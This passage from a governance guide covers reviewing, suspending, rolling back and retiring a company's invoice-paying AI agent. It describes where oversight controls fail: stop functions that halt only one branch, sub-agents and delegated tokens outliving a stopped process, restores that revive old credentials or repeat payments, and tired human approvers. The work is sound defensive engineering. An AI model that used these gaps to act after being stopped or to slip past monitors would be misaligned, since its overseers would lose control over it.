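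The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, because paying suppliers is not among the areas the law firm Arthur Cox lists: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. That could change if the company began using the agent to rate the clerks' accuracy, since employment is on the list. The company could then become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the agent's code. The original provider would have to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

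### Triggers for the invoice agent

The invoice agent can keep running during a review if the software can exclude the changed part and the rest still works safely. It has to stop if the change could affect everything it does, as with a new model or edited instructions. Okafor can ask others to prepare a decision, but only he, or Costa in his absence, can sign it. Any change that extends the agent's purpose or raises its payment limit also needs the finance director's consent.

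| Trigger | Who decides | Does the agent run meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier announces the model's retirement | Okafor, after an engineer's tests | Yes, on the present model |
| The supplier returns a different model version | Okafor, after an engineer's tests | No |
| Response tests suggest a change under the same model name | Okafor, after an engineer's tests | Yes, unless its test tasks go worse |
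| Somebody edits the instructions without approval | Okafor | No |
| A tool that writes data or moves money changes | Okafor | Yes, without that tool |
| A read-only tool gains authority or fails its probes | Okafor | Yes, without that tool |
| A publisher releases a new version of a skill | Okafor, after an engineer's review | Yes, on the approved version |
| An advisory reports a serious flaw in an installed skill | Okafor | Yes, without that skill |
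| A memory entry looks out of date | Costa | Yes, with the entry in quarantine |
| Somebody has planted a memory entry | Okafor, after an investigation | No |
| The agent's role gains a permission | Okafor | Yes, without the new permission |
| A credential leaks | IT revokes it; Okafor decides on the restart | No |
| Behaviour passes its alarm threshold | Costa | Yes; past 1.5 times the threshold, a clerk approves each payment |
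| Another system that supplies its data changes | Okafor, after an engineer's tests | Yes, with a clerk approving each payment |
| A new kind of invoice or a new tax rule appears | Okafor | Yes, but the affected invoices go to clerks |
| The owner leaves or changes post | The finance director names a successor | Yes, under the deputy |
| The approval reaches its end date | Okafor | Only without payments, for 14 days |

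The last three rows don't depend on a technical change. A program can detect a new owner or an expired date, but somebody in the tax department has to tell Okafor about a new rule.

### The 89-day study of the MCP registry

Knowing in advance which components will change would save work. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) tested whether an auditor could know this for MCP servers. Bharti reconstructed 120 snapshots of the official MCP registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Over those 89 days the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966, and 19,099 different servers appeared in it. For each snapshot, Bharti hashed every server's entry and, separately, its description, which is at most 100 characters long.

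On a typical day just under 1.5% of the entries changed. It is tempting to turn this daily rate into a monthly one by compounding:

```text
Unchanged after 30 days:   (1 − 0.01465)^30 ≈ 0.642
Changed after 30 days:     1 − 0.642        ≈ 35.8%
```

Only 11.9% of the entries had actually changed after 30 days. After 89 days, Bharti measured 19%, compared with the 73% predicted by compounding, though the 19% figure comes mostly from overlapping groups of early servers.

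Compounding assumes that each day's changes are spread at random over all the servers. Suppose there are 100 servers and one change a day for 30 days. If the changes fall at random, about 26 servers will have changed, but if the same three servers change ten times each, only those three will have changed. The registry is closer to the second case. The busiest 5% of servers accounted for 61% of the changes, and three-quarters never changed.

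Despite this concentration, reviewing only the 5% of servers that changed most in the past would miss most of those that change later. Bharti ranked the servers by their changes in the first part of the period and checked the ranking against changes in the rest. The top 5% included only about 20% of the ranked servers whose descriptions later changed, and about 10% when servers that arrived after the ranking are counted too.

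Past changes help to predict future ones. A server whose description had changed in the first half of the period had a 13.8% chance of another change in the second half, compared with 2.8% for the others. But when Bharti made the first ranking, only 5% of servers had any earlier change of description, so there was no information for ranking the rest. The ranking also couldn't include servers that didn't exist yet.

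Bharti therefore recommends two other controls. A hash trigger starts a new check as soon as a description changes, whatever the server's history, which means about 39 checks a day for the whole registry. A periodic sweep checks every server, including new arrivals, and picks up anything the trigger missed. A weekly sweep would take about 2,700 checks a day and a monthly one about 630. The invoice agent has only three servers, so the company can check all of them every time without ranking them.

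Bharti also runs a scanner that checks registry descriptions, and its records can be used to compare hashes with expiry dates. Of 18,543 stored verdicts, 747 applied to a description that the registry no longer carried. Only 13 of these had expired, so expiry dates alone would have left the other 734 in force. In 379 cases the verdict was already out of date when issued, because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. The scanner now rejects any copy more than 24 hours old. These counts come from one scanner, and Bharti has not released its records.

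Bharti studied only the registry text, not the tool definitions that servers send to agents or the code behind them. Some of the three-quarters of servers with stable entries may have changed what their tools do, so a stable entry is no reason to stop testing the tools.

### How long a change stands without review

Suppose Okafor reviews the whole agent every 90 days and has no triggers. A change is equally likely to occur on any day, so it stands for 45 days on average before he reviews it. Now suppose that triggers catch 90% of changes within a day:

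```text
0.9 × 1 day + 0.1 × 45 days = 5.4 days
```

This calculation makes several assumptions:

- Changes arrive evenly through the year, including those that the triggers miss.
- A change that a trigger catches stands for a full day. If the software blocks it before the agent can use it, the true figure is zero.
- Every full review takes place on time and finds every change still standing.
- Somebody decides as soon as a change comes to light.

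| Full review every | Caught by triggers | Average time a change stands |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | None | 45 days |
| 30 days | None | 15 days |
| 365 days | 90% | 19 days |
| 90 days | 90% | 5.4 days |
| 30 days | 90% | 2.4 days |
| 90 days | 97% | 2.3 days |

Adding triggers to quarterly reviews helps more than switching to monthly reviews without triggers. With triggers in place, raising their coverage from 90% to 97% helps as much as tripling the number of reviews.

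The third assumption matters most. If each full review finds only half of the remaining changes, a change that the triggers missed goes undetected for 135 days on average, and the overall average rises from 5.4 to 14.4 days. The 90% catch rate for triggers is also a guess. Triggers should catch nearly every change to a tool definition or a permission, but far fewer changes in behaviour, as the eleven-week test of ProbeID showed.

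An average of 5.4 days can be misleading, because most changes go unreviewed for a day at most and the rest for weeks. Those that go unreviewed for weeks are likely to include the hardest to notice, such as a purpose that has ended or a tool that now copies data elsewhere. Reviewers would miss these again if they only read the trigger log, so a full review has to include other ways of examining the agent.

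### Hours of work in a year

The estimate below covers the invoice agent for one year. The counts and times are guesses, which the company should replace with figures from its own records after a few months.

| Work | Times a year | Owner or deputy, hours each | Others, hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 4 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Changed tool | 12 | 0.5 | 1 | 18 |
| Skill update | 4 | 1 | 6 | 28 |
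| Edited instructions | 6 | 0.5 | 2 | 15 |
| Changed permission or credential | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 12 |
| Behavioural alarm | 8 | 2 | 1 | 24 |
| Memory test | 12 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 24 |
| Model replacement | 1 | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| **Total** | | **63** | **138** | **201** |

This comes to about five weeks of one person's work, or roughly half a minute for each of the 25,000 invoices. If the agent saves the clerks only a few seconds per invoice, the company should not run it.

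Monthly full reviews would add 64 hours a year and shorten the average from 5.4 to 2.4 days. An engineer might achieve the same result permanently by spending those hours once on better triggers. For an agent that only searches public documents, one full review a year could be enough.

Review hours don't have to grow in proportion to the number of agents. NIST allows a single approval for identical copies of a system at several sites, with an official at each site accepting the local risk. If ten subsidiaries ran the same invoice agent, one team could review the model, skills and tools for all of them. Each subsidiary would still have to review its own copy's permissions, memory store and owner.

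### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. The same problem could easily arise in maintenance, because pinning whole definitions produced 2,004 requests for re-approval in the study of 39 MCP servers.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of a coding agent's requests for permission to take single actions. Most of these actions were probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little. In a more informative experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 13.6% of cases, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

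The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

Having people check as well as the classifier would have added very little. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed:

```text
Classifier alone:          937 of 1,053 = 89.0%
Classifier plus testers:   943 of 1,053 = 89.6%
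```

These results call for caution because the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and an accounts manager may look harder at a request that concerns the company's money. Anthropic also sells the product and used these results to justify making automatic approval the default for most of its plans in August. Even so, with a catch rate of 13.6%, a more careful group could catch three times as many of the commands and still miss most of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

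The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. Some of these rejections are surely about preferences rather than safety, but a plan shows the whole task at once, and people evidently read it. A full review of an agent is more like a plan than a permission request, so reviewers may be less prone to fatigue. Anthropic's data can't settle this, because they don't cover periodic reviews of components.

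The case for frequent review is that a shorter interval leaves less time for a bad change to do harm. This holds only if the reviews stay careful. Suppose that a quarterly review finds 90% of the outstanding changes, while a hurried monthly one finds 40%. The average time that a change stands is half an interval, plus one further interval for every review that misses it:

```text
Quarterly:   45 + 90 × 0.1/0.9 = 55 days
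Monthly:     15 + 30 × 0.6/0.4 = 60 days
```

In this example the company would do three times as many reviews and be slightly worse off. The percentages are invented, but they show how quickly inattention can cancel the benefit of a shorter interval.

Okafor can reduce the number of requests by leaving exact comparisons to software and reviewing all the changes in a release together. To test his attention, IT could add a fake change to his review twice a year, such as a new tool that exports the supplier register, and see whether he refuses it. As in the experiment, the fake change should do nothing if he approves it.

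### The evidence for a full review

Marsh's approvals from March end on 16 September, two days after Okafor takes over. Under NIST's framework, a new official who finds the risk acceptable signs a new decision and takes over responsibility. An official who only sets new terms for the old approval can't extend its end date. Okafor has reviewed the four credentials, but not the rest of the agent. The baselines that Marsh signed in early September approved only the tax-field skill, so they don't extend the other approvals. If each new baseline renewed everything in it, a company that updated one skill a month would never have to review the other components.

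Okafor therefore carries out a full review on 15 September.

| Question | Evidence | What he finds |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company still want this work done? | The finance director's answer | Yes |
| What has changed since March? | Every difference between the first baseline and the running agent | A new skill version, new memory rules, narrower credentials |
| Does the agent still work correctly? | The 200 test invoices | No type of task has become worse |
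| Did it stay within its authority? | 60 payments, traced from the bank statement | All matched an order |
| What went wrong? | Incidents, and alarms that nobody answered in time | A forged email in August; no money lost |
| Do the checks still work? | The log of nightly comparisons and a harmless test change | Four runs failed in July and nobody noticed |
| Who could stop it tonight? | A phone call to the deputy after working hours | Costa answers but has no login for the bank's website |

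The second question uses the first baseline, not the latest one, because changes that each looked harmless may have added up.

For the payments, Okafor follows the principle in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that somebody should be able to trace every consequential action to a person, show that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. If sixty randomly sampled payments are all correct, an error rate above 5% is unlikely. The paper also describes limits on combined actions as a major unsolved problem. The agent can't make a payment of €5,000 or more, but thirty payments of €4,900 to one supplier would come to €147,000, so Okafor also checks the total for each supplier.

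For moderate- and high-impact systems, NIST wants the information to come from people with no stake in the result. The engineer who maintains the company's copy of the tax-field skill shouldn't test it, so a colleague from internal audit runs the test invoices. The evidence also has to be recent, so the lists of components and permissions can be no more than a day old when Okafor signs.

### The decision and its end date

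Okafor can let the agent continue as it is, reduce its authority or stop it. He can also reject a single component and keep the rest. Any increase in authority should be a separate request with its own tests, because a reviewer who has just read seven good answers may grant it too readily.

NIST's authorisation decisions contain the decision itself, its terms, an end date or review frequency, and any events that would reopen it. Okafor's record has the same parts:

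```text
decision:      continue with less authority
baseline:      7
terms:         a clerk approves every payment until IT has added an
               alarm for failed nightly comparisons
               the bank gives Costa a login by 18 September
next review:   14 December 2026
review early:  after any event in the trigger table
signed:        Daniel Okafor, 15 September 2026
```

IT adds the alarm on 25 September, and the agent goes back to scheduling payments below €5,000 by itself. If IT had ignored the terms, Okafor could have withdrawn the approval, even if every payment had been correct. NIST lists failure to maintain effective monitoring as a possible ground for withdrawing approval.

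An approval can also lapse because nobody makes a decision. In a company without a rule for this, the agent simply carries on, and the end date has no effect. **A lapsed approval should reduce the agent's authority automatically.** For the invoice agent, the steps could be:

1. On 30 November a program sends Okafor and Costa the evidence for the review.
2. If neither has signed by 14 December, the agent's bank certificate expires. The agent still matches invoices, but the clerks schedule about 70 more payments a day by hand.
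3. On 28 December the agent stops altogether.

The second step takes effect when the certificate expires, even if everybody forgets about the review. The two weeks without payments also create much less pressure to sign unread evidence on the last afternoon than an immediate full stop would, since the company can still pay its suppliers.

Other agents need a different fallback. If an agent that installs security patches stops without warning, the computers it maintains remain open to attack. Its owner could let it keep installing patches that a person has already approved, but stop it from choosing new ones.

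The finance director may extend an approval once, by up to 14 days, and must record the reason. If the company extended every approval by the full 14 days, its 90-day review interval would become 104 days, and without triggers the average change would wait 52 days for review rather than 45.

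## Suspending, rolling back and retiring components

Okafor's decision to reduce the invoice agent's authority or stop it takes effect only when somebody changes the running systems. There are five ways to do this. The order of the steps matters because an investigator may lose evidence if IT deletes files first, and another wrong payment may go out if IT leaves blocking payments until last.

| Action | When to use it | Steps, in order |
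|---|---|---|
| Narrow the agent's authority | Most of its work is sound, but one kind of action is too risky | Lower the limit in the bank's and accounting systems; tell the clerks what to take over; test that the agent can no longer do it |
| Suspend one component | A tool, skill or memory entry is suspect | Block new uses; check uses already under way; keep a copy; test the agent without it |
| Stop the agent | The fault could affect everything it does | Block new outside actions; start the fallback; stop the process, sub-agents and schedules; revoke credentials; account for unfinished work |
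| Restore an earlier state | A recent change caused the fault | Stop the agent; list its outside actions since the saved state; restore; reapply later restrictions and deletions; resume under supervision |
| Retire the agent | Nobody needs the work, or something else does it | Move the work; save the records; revoke credentials; remove schedules; delete memory; prove that nothing still runs |

Narrowing what an agent can do doesn't require a new credential. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority a credential grants from the part of it the agent can use at a given time. The invoice agent's bank certificate can stay valid while the company's payment software holds every transfer for a clerk to review, and the company can later lift the restriction by changing one setting.

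A suspension needs a condition for ending it and a rule for what happens if nobody acts. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a paused agent resumes when its condition holds or when an optional time limit runs out. Resuming at the time limit is reasonable for an agent waiting on a slow server, but a payment waiting for a clerk's answer should lapse if none comes in time.

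### Why a stopped process can still act

An agent's process is the program running on one machine. Stopping it doesn't end what the agent has set in motion elsewhere:

- A scheduled job belongs to the operating system or a cloud service, which starts a new process at the set time.
- A delegated token, held by a sub-agent or another service, can outlast the original token, as the revocation tests showed.
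- A copied memory sits in another agent's store, and that agent can act on it whether or not the first one still exists.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an administrator who receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token and sees the process exit. A remote worker can still complete the action because a queue has already accepted the agent's message. Deleting the worker may be wrong, because it may also serve another department under separate, valid authority.

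In the tests, a late action went through in all three runs where the only safeguard was cancelling the task or retiring its authority at the source. It failed in all four runs where the receiving service also refused anything sent under the retired authority. The test suite was small and used no real outside providers, but it shows why the bank's refusal matters more than a message that the agent has stopped.

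The stop functions in agent frameworks, the software kits used to build agents, have similar gaps. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six frameworks. Five can pause to ask for approval before an action, but in all five the pause held only the branch of work that had asked. Actions running in parallel went ahead, so a person could reject a plan after part of it had been carried out. Live models triggered this fault in 215 of 1,200 runs, although on more realistic customer-service tasks they made changes one at a time and avoided it. Some actions also finished after a framework had reported a cancellation or timeout. To fix these faults, Khan added a separate gate that holds, releases or refuses each action. It blocked every violation Khan had measured and added about a millisecond per change, but it works only if every action passes through it.

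After stopping an agent, the company has to establish whether any more payments can go out and which ones already have. In *TrustBound*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) give the example of a $200 hotel payment whose confirmation never arrives. Pausing the agent doesn't recall the payment, and even if the company knows that no more payments can go out, it still doesn't know whether this one did. They proved in the proof assistant Lean that a payment service can settle both questions if it records each payment before authorising it, blocks new ones, and then obtains a final outcome for every recorded payment. The guarantee fails if a second credential bypasses the service, because the records would omit any payments made with it.

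For the invoice agent, a full stop could go like this:

1. Okafor or Costa makes the payment software refuse new transfers, and the clerks take over urgent invoices.
2. IT withdraws every open approval request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a late click on a request still on screen can run the step.
3. IT stops the process and any sub-agents, then disables the scheduled jobs that could restart them.
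4. IT revokes the agent's credentials, including tokens it passed on.
5. A clerk checks the bank's queue, as the emergency procedure already requires, and lists the completed transfers.
6. Okafor records each outside service as stopped, still active or unknown.

The last category comes from Zhu and Wang, who never treat silence or a timeout as proof that something has stopped. If the software vendor can't confirm that its server has no queued work, the correct entry is "unknown" and somebody has to keep checking.

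A company can also prepare in case nobody reaches the sub-agents. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that a sub-agent can use only while it keeps receiving proof that its parent agent is running. If the proof stops arriving, the sub-agent loses its authority within a known time.

### What an old state can bring back

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state, and a rollback returns the agent to it. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) points out that administrators routinely return to an earlier release when a new one crashes or exposes a flaw. The older release may have known flaws of its own, so somebody should check for them before rolling back.

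Suppose IT restores a full backup of the invoice agent from 1 July. The memory store regains the bad summary about bank details that the company deleted in August, and the instructions lose the rule that Marsh added in its place. The agent also loses Marsh's block on `update_supplier`, a tool that the accounting server gained later in July. Because the restored agent connects to today's server, it can use that tool while relying on the bad summary, which was not possible on 1 July.

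The accounting system would still block the change, because Okafor removed the agent's permission in September. If the backup also covered the accounting system's roles, restoring it would bring that permission back too. Rolling back the agent doesn't remove restrictions that other systems enforce, so the important ones belong in those systems.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such mismatches by restoring a random checkpoint in each of 1,735 runs across five frameworks. In 67% of runs the checkpoint had left out internal state that the agent depended on, and in 28% it combined parts saved at different moments. In one example, an agent removes malware from some files, which then pass a scan. A rollback restores the infected versions but keeps the scan result, so the agent releases the files as clean. The researchers counted any mismatch that could alter a task's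 outcome, so many of their cases are ordinary errors rather than security failures. Snapshots of a whole virtual machine had neither problem, but they can't restore the state of a bank or mail server.

A rollback can lose track of a valid credential or bring back an old one. If an agent obtains a new key and crashes before recording it, the rollback erases the only trace of the key, which stays valid. A user of HashiCorp Vault, a product for storing secrets, reported that a single-use token had reappeared after a restore and that nobody could revoke it.

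A rollback should therefore cover as little as possible. When it has to remove harmful content, it must also remove everything derived from that content, as when a memory entry is deleted. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes also checking skills, permissions and shared files for derived content.

### How a restored agent repeats an action

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep state between sessions. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, and the researchers found none that reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required. They treat recovery as a risk in itself, because a restored agent may repeat a payment or use authority it has already used up.

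Their evidence comes from Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, who explain the mechanism with a $500 transfer:

1. The agent saves a checkpoint, generates a random reference and sends the payment.
2. The bank pays, but the agent crashes while it is fetching a receipt.
3. The framework restores the checkpoint, which contains no record of the payment.
4. The agent generates a different reference and tries again. The bank recognises duplicates by their reference, finds no match and pays another $500.

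Programmers usually make retries safe by resending exactly the same request, so that the receiving service can ignore the duplicate. But a language model generates its request again for each retry, and small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text even at temperature zero.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank, cloud provider and approval service. All ten runs with a restore duplicated the action, and none of the ten without one did. Ten runs are enough to establish the mechanism, but the true rate of duplication after a restore in this set-up could be as low as about 74%.

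They also restored an agent to the moment after it had received a single-use approval. When the approval service checked only the signature, the agent reused the approval in both attempts. When the service kept a list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt. Two attempts are too few to establish a rate, but the result follows from the design because a service without such a list can't detect reuse.

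Part of the payment problem would arise even without a language model, because any program that generates a random reference after its checkpoint will generate a new one when it is restored. If ordinary software had derived the reference from the invoice number, the simulated bank would have recognised the duplicate.

ACRFence, the proposed defence, sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible call with its result. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the record:

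| New call after the restore | Response |
|---|---|
| Same meaning as a recorded call | Return the recorded result without acting again |
| Different recipient or purpose | Block the call, show the earlier record and require an explicit decision to start a new branch |
| Uses an approval that the agent has already spent | Warn the agent before it makes the call |

Returning the recorded result is called replaying it. The restored agent receives the record of the successful payment and continues from there, and the bank never receives a second request. Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but have not built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or be deceived. For invoices, an exact check of the invoice number would be safer than a model's judgement.

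The software also has to recover from a crash that falls between an action and the saving of its record. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that paid money, sent messages or changed outside resources, and interrupted each one at that point. When the agent acted first, which risks repeating the action, recovery failed in 90 cases. When it saved first, which risks skipping the action, recovery failed in 93. The software therefore needs to record the intended action, carry it out, and then record the result. If it later finds an intended action with no result, it should check with the bank what happened before doing anything else.

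Owners should test how their own framework behaves on restart. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) found that LangGraph skips finished work after a pause for approval but repeats it after a crash. CrewAI repeated finished steps, contrary to its documentation. When several LangGraph processes resumed from the same approval at once, nearly every one carried out the approved action. A shared record of used approvals fixed this by allowing only one process to proceed.

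### One payment after the checkpoint

On 16 November Okafor approves version 1.3 of the invoice agent's matching skill. The next morning a clerk notices that the new version ignores discounts for early payment, and Okafor decides to return to version 1.2 and to the checkpoint from 08:55. The agent has paid one invoice since that checkpoint, number 23904, for €4,120. The correct amount, with the 2% discount, was €4,037.60.

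If IT restored the checkpoint without asking the bank, this would happen:

| Time | Agent's record of the invoice | Transfers at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 08:55, checkpoint | Matched, unpaid | None |
| 09:06, payment | Paid | €4,120 |
| 09:45, restore | Matched, unpaid | €4,120 |
| 09:47, agent resumes | Paid | €4,120 and €4,037.60 |

The corrected skill calculates a different amount, so a check for identical requests would miss the duplicate. The check has to use the supplier and invoice number. The company proceeds as follows:

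1. At 09:30 Costa blocks new payments, and IT stops the agent and copies its current state and log.
2. A clerk lists every transfer since 08:55 on the bank's website, including queued ones. There is only one, and the bank has completed it.
3. IT restores the old skill and the list of unfinished work. The instructions, memory, permissions and tool blocks stay as they are now.
4. Before the agent starts, an engineer marks invoice 23904 as paid and adds the bank's transfer number.
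5. The engineer submits the invoice again on a copy of the system that can't reach the bank. The payment software returns the recorded transfer and sends nothing.
6. Okafor signs a new baseline with version 1.2, and a clerk approves each payment for the rest of the day.

The rollback can't recover the overpayment, so a clerk asks the supplier for a credit of €82.40. If the bank had been unable to confirm whether the transfer went through, the invoice would have stayed with a clerk until the bank could.

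### The cost of stopping and the fallback

Suppose a clerk needs five minutes to schedule a payment and seven to match an invoice. For the agent's 100 invoices and 70 payments a day, the fallback would take:

```text
Payments suspended:   70 × 5                = 350 minutes   ≈ 6 hours a day
Agent stopped:        (70 × 5) + (100 × 7)  = 1,050 minutes = 17.5 hours a day
```

If the clerks can spare ten hours a day between them, they can cover suspended payments indefinitely. A full stop would leave 75 hours of unfinished work after ten working days. An owner who knows these figures is less likely to hesitate over a suspension, or to order a full stop when a smaller measure would do. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends narrowing an agent's scope where termination would cause serious loss, and agreeing on notice periods before anything goes wrong.

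Owners have few public examples of agent recovery or rollback to copy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 papers and other public documents about agents and found that only two clearly described either one, though the systems may have undisclosed controls.

The company should rehearse its fallback at least twice a year, once by suspending payments and once by stopping the agent for a whole day. During each rehearsal, the clerks work from the written procedure with their own logins, while somebody counts finished invoices and late payments. A rehearsal would have shown before September that Costa had no login for the bank's website. The company could also need the same fallback at a time it didn't choose, if it is forced to retire a model.

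The rehearsal has to include the restart. While the agent is off, clerks pay invoices that its list still shows as unpaid. Unless somebody updates the list before the restart, the agent will pay those invoices again, as it would after a careless rollback.

### Retiring the agent

Suppose the company hands invoice processing to an outside firm at the end of January. NHIMG, an industry group, advises moving live work to a successor or a manual fallback before revoking access. *Agent Decommissioning*, a playbook for financial firms, calls for a different order after an attack: emergency suspension, then an investigation, then retirement. In both cases the company should delete the agent's memory late, because it may contain evidence, or facts that the successor needs. The agent system in *L3M* (2026) first removes an agent's ability to run and its authority, starting with the most deeply nested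 sub-agents, and deletes its memory later.

| Item | What the company does | Proof of completion |
|---|---|---|
| Dependants | Search the logs for every person, system and agent that uses the agent's output, and move each to the new firm | A week without requests from any of them |
| Unfinished work | Hand over open invoices; confirm or cancel queued transfers | The open list is empty and matches the bank's records |
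| Logs | Archive baselines, approvals and action records for as long as payment records must be kept | An engineer reconstructs one old payment from the archive |
| Credentials | Revoke all four, plus any that the agent passed on | A test call with each one fails |
| Schedules | Remove the mailbox schedule, skill updates and automatic requests from other services | No scheduler lists a job for the agent |
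| Memory | Give reviewed facts to the new firm; delete the store and its copies, and set an end date for backups | Searches for known entries find nothing |
| Identity | Close the account but keep a record marked "retired" | A login attempt fails and appears in the log |

Retiring an agent requires closing its account as well as revoking its credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a revoked agent may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, which leaves a dormant risk. Pillar Security's *Untracked Agent Decommissioning* gives the example of a retired pilot agent whose identity, tool connections and nightly task stay active for months.

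Okafor signs the final record only when every row has its proof. For services the company can't inspect, such as the bank's, he needs both a failed test call and written confirmation that no work remains in the queue. IT should keep monitoring the old account for longer than the longest interval between scheduled jobs. Monitoring that ended in February, for example, would miss a yearly job for December invoices.
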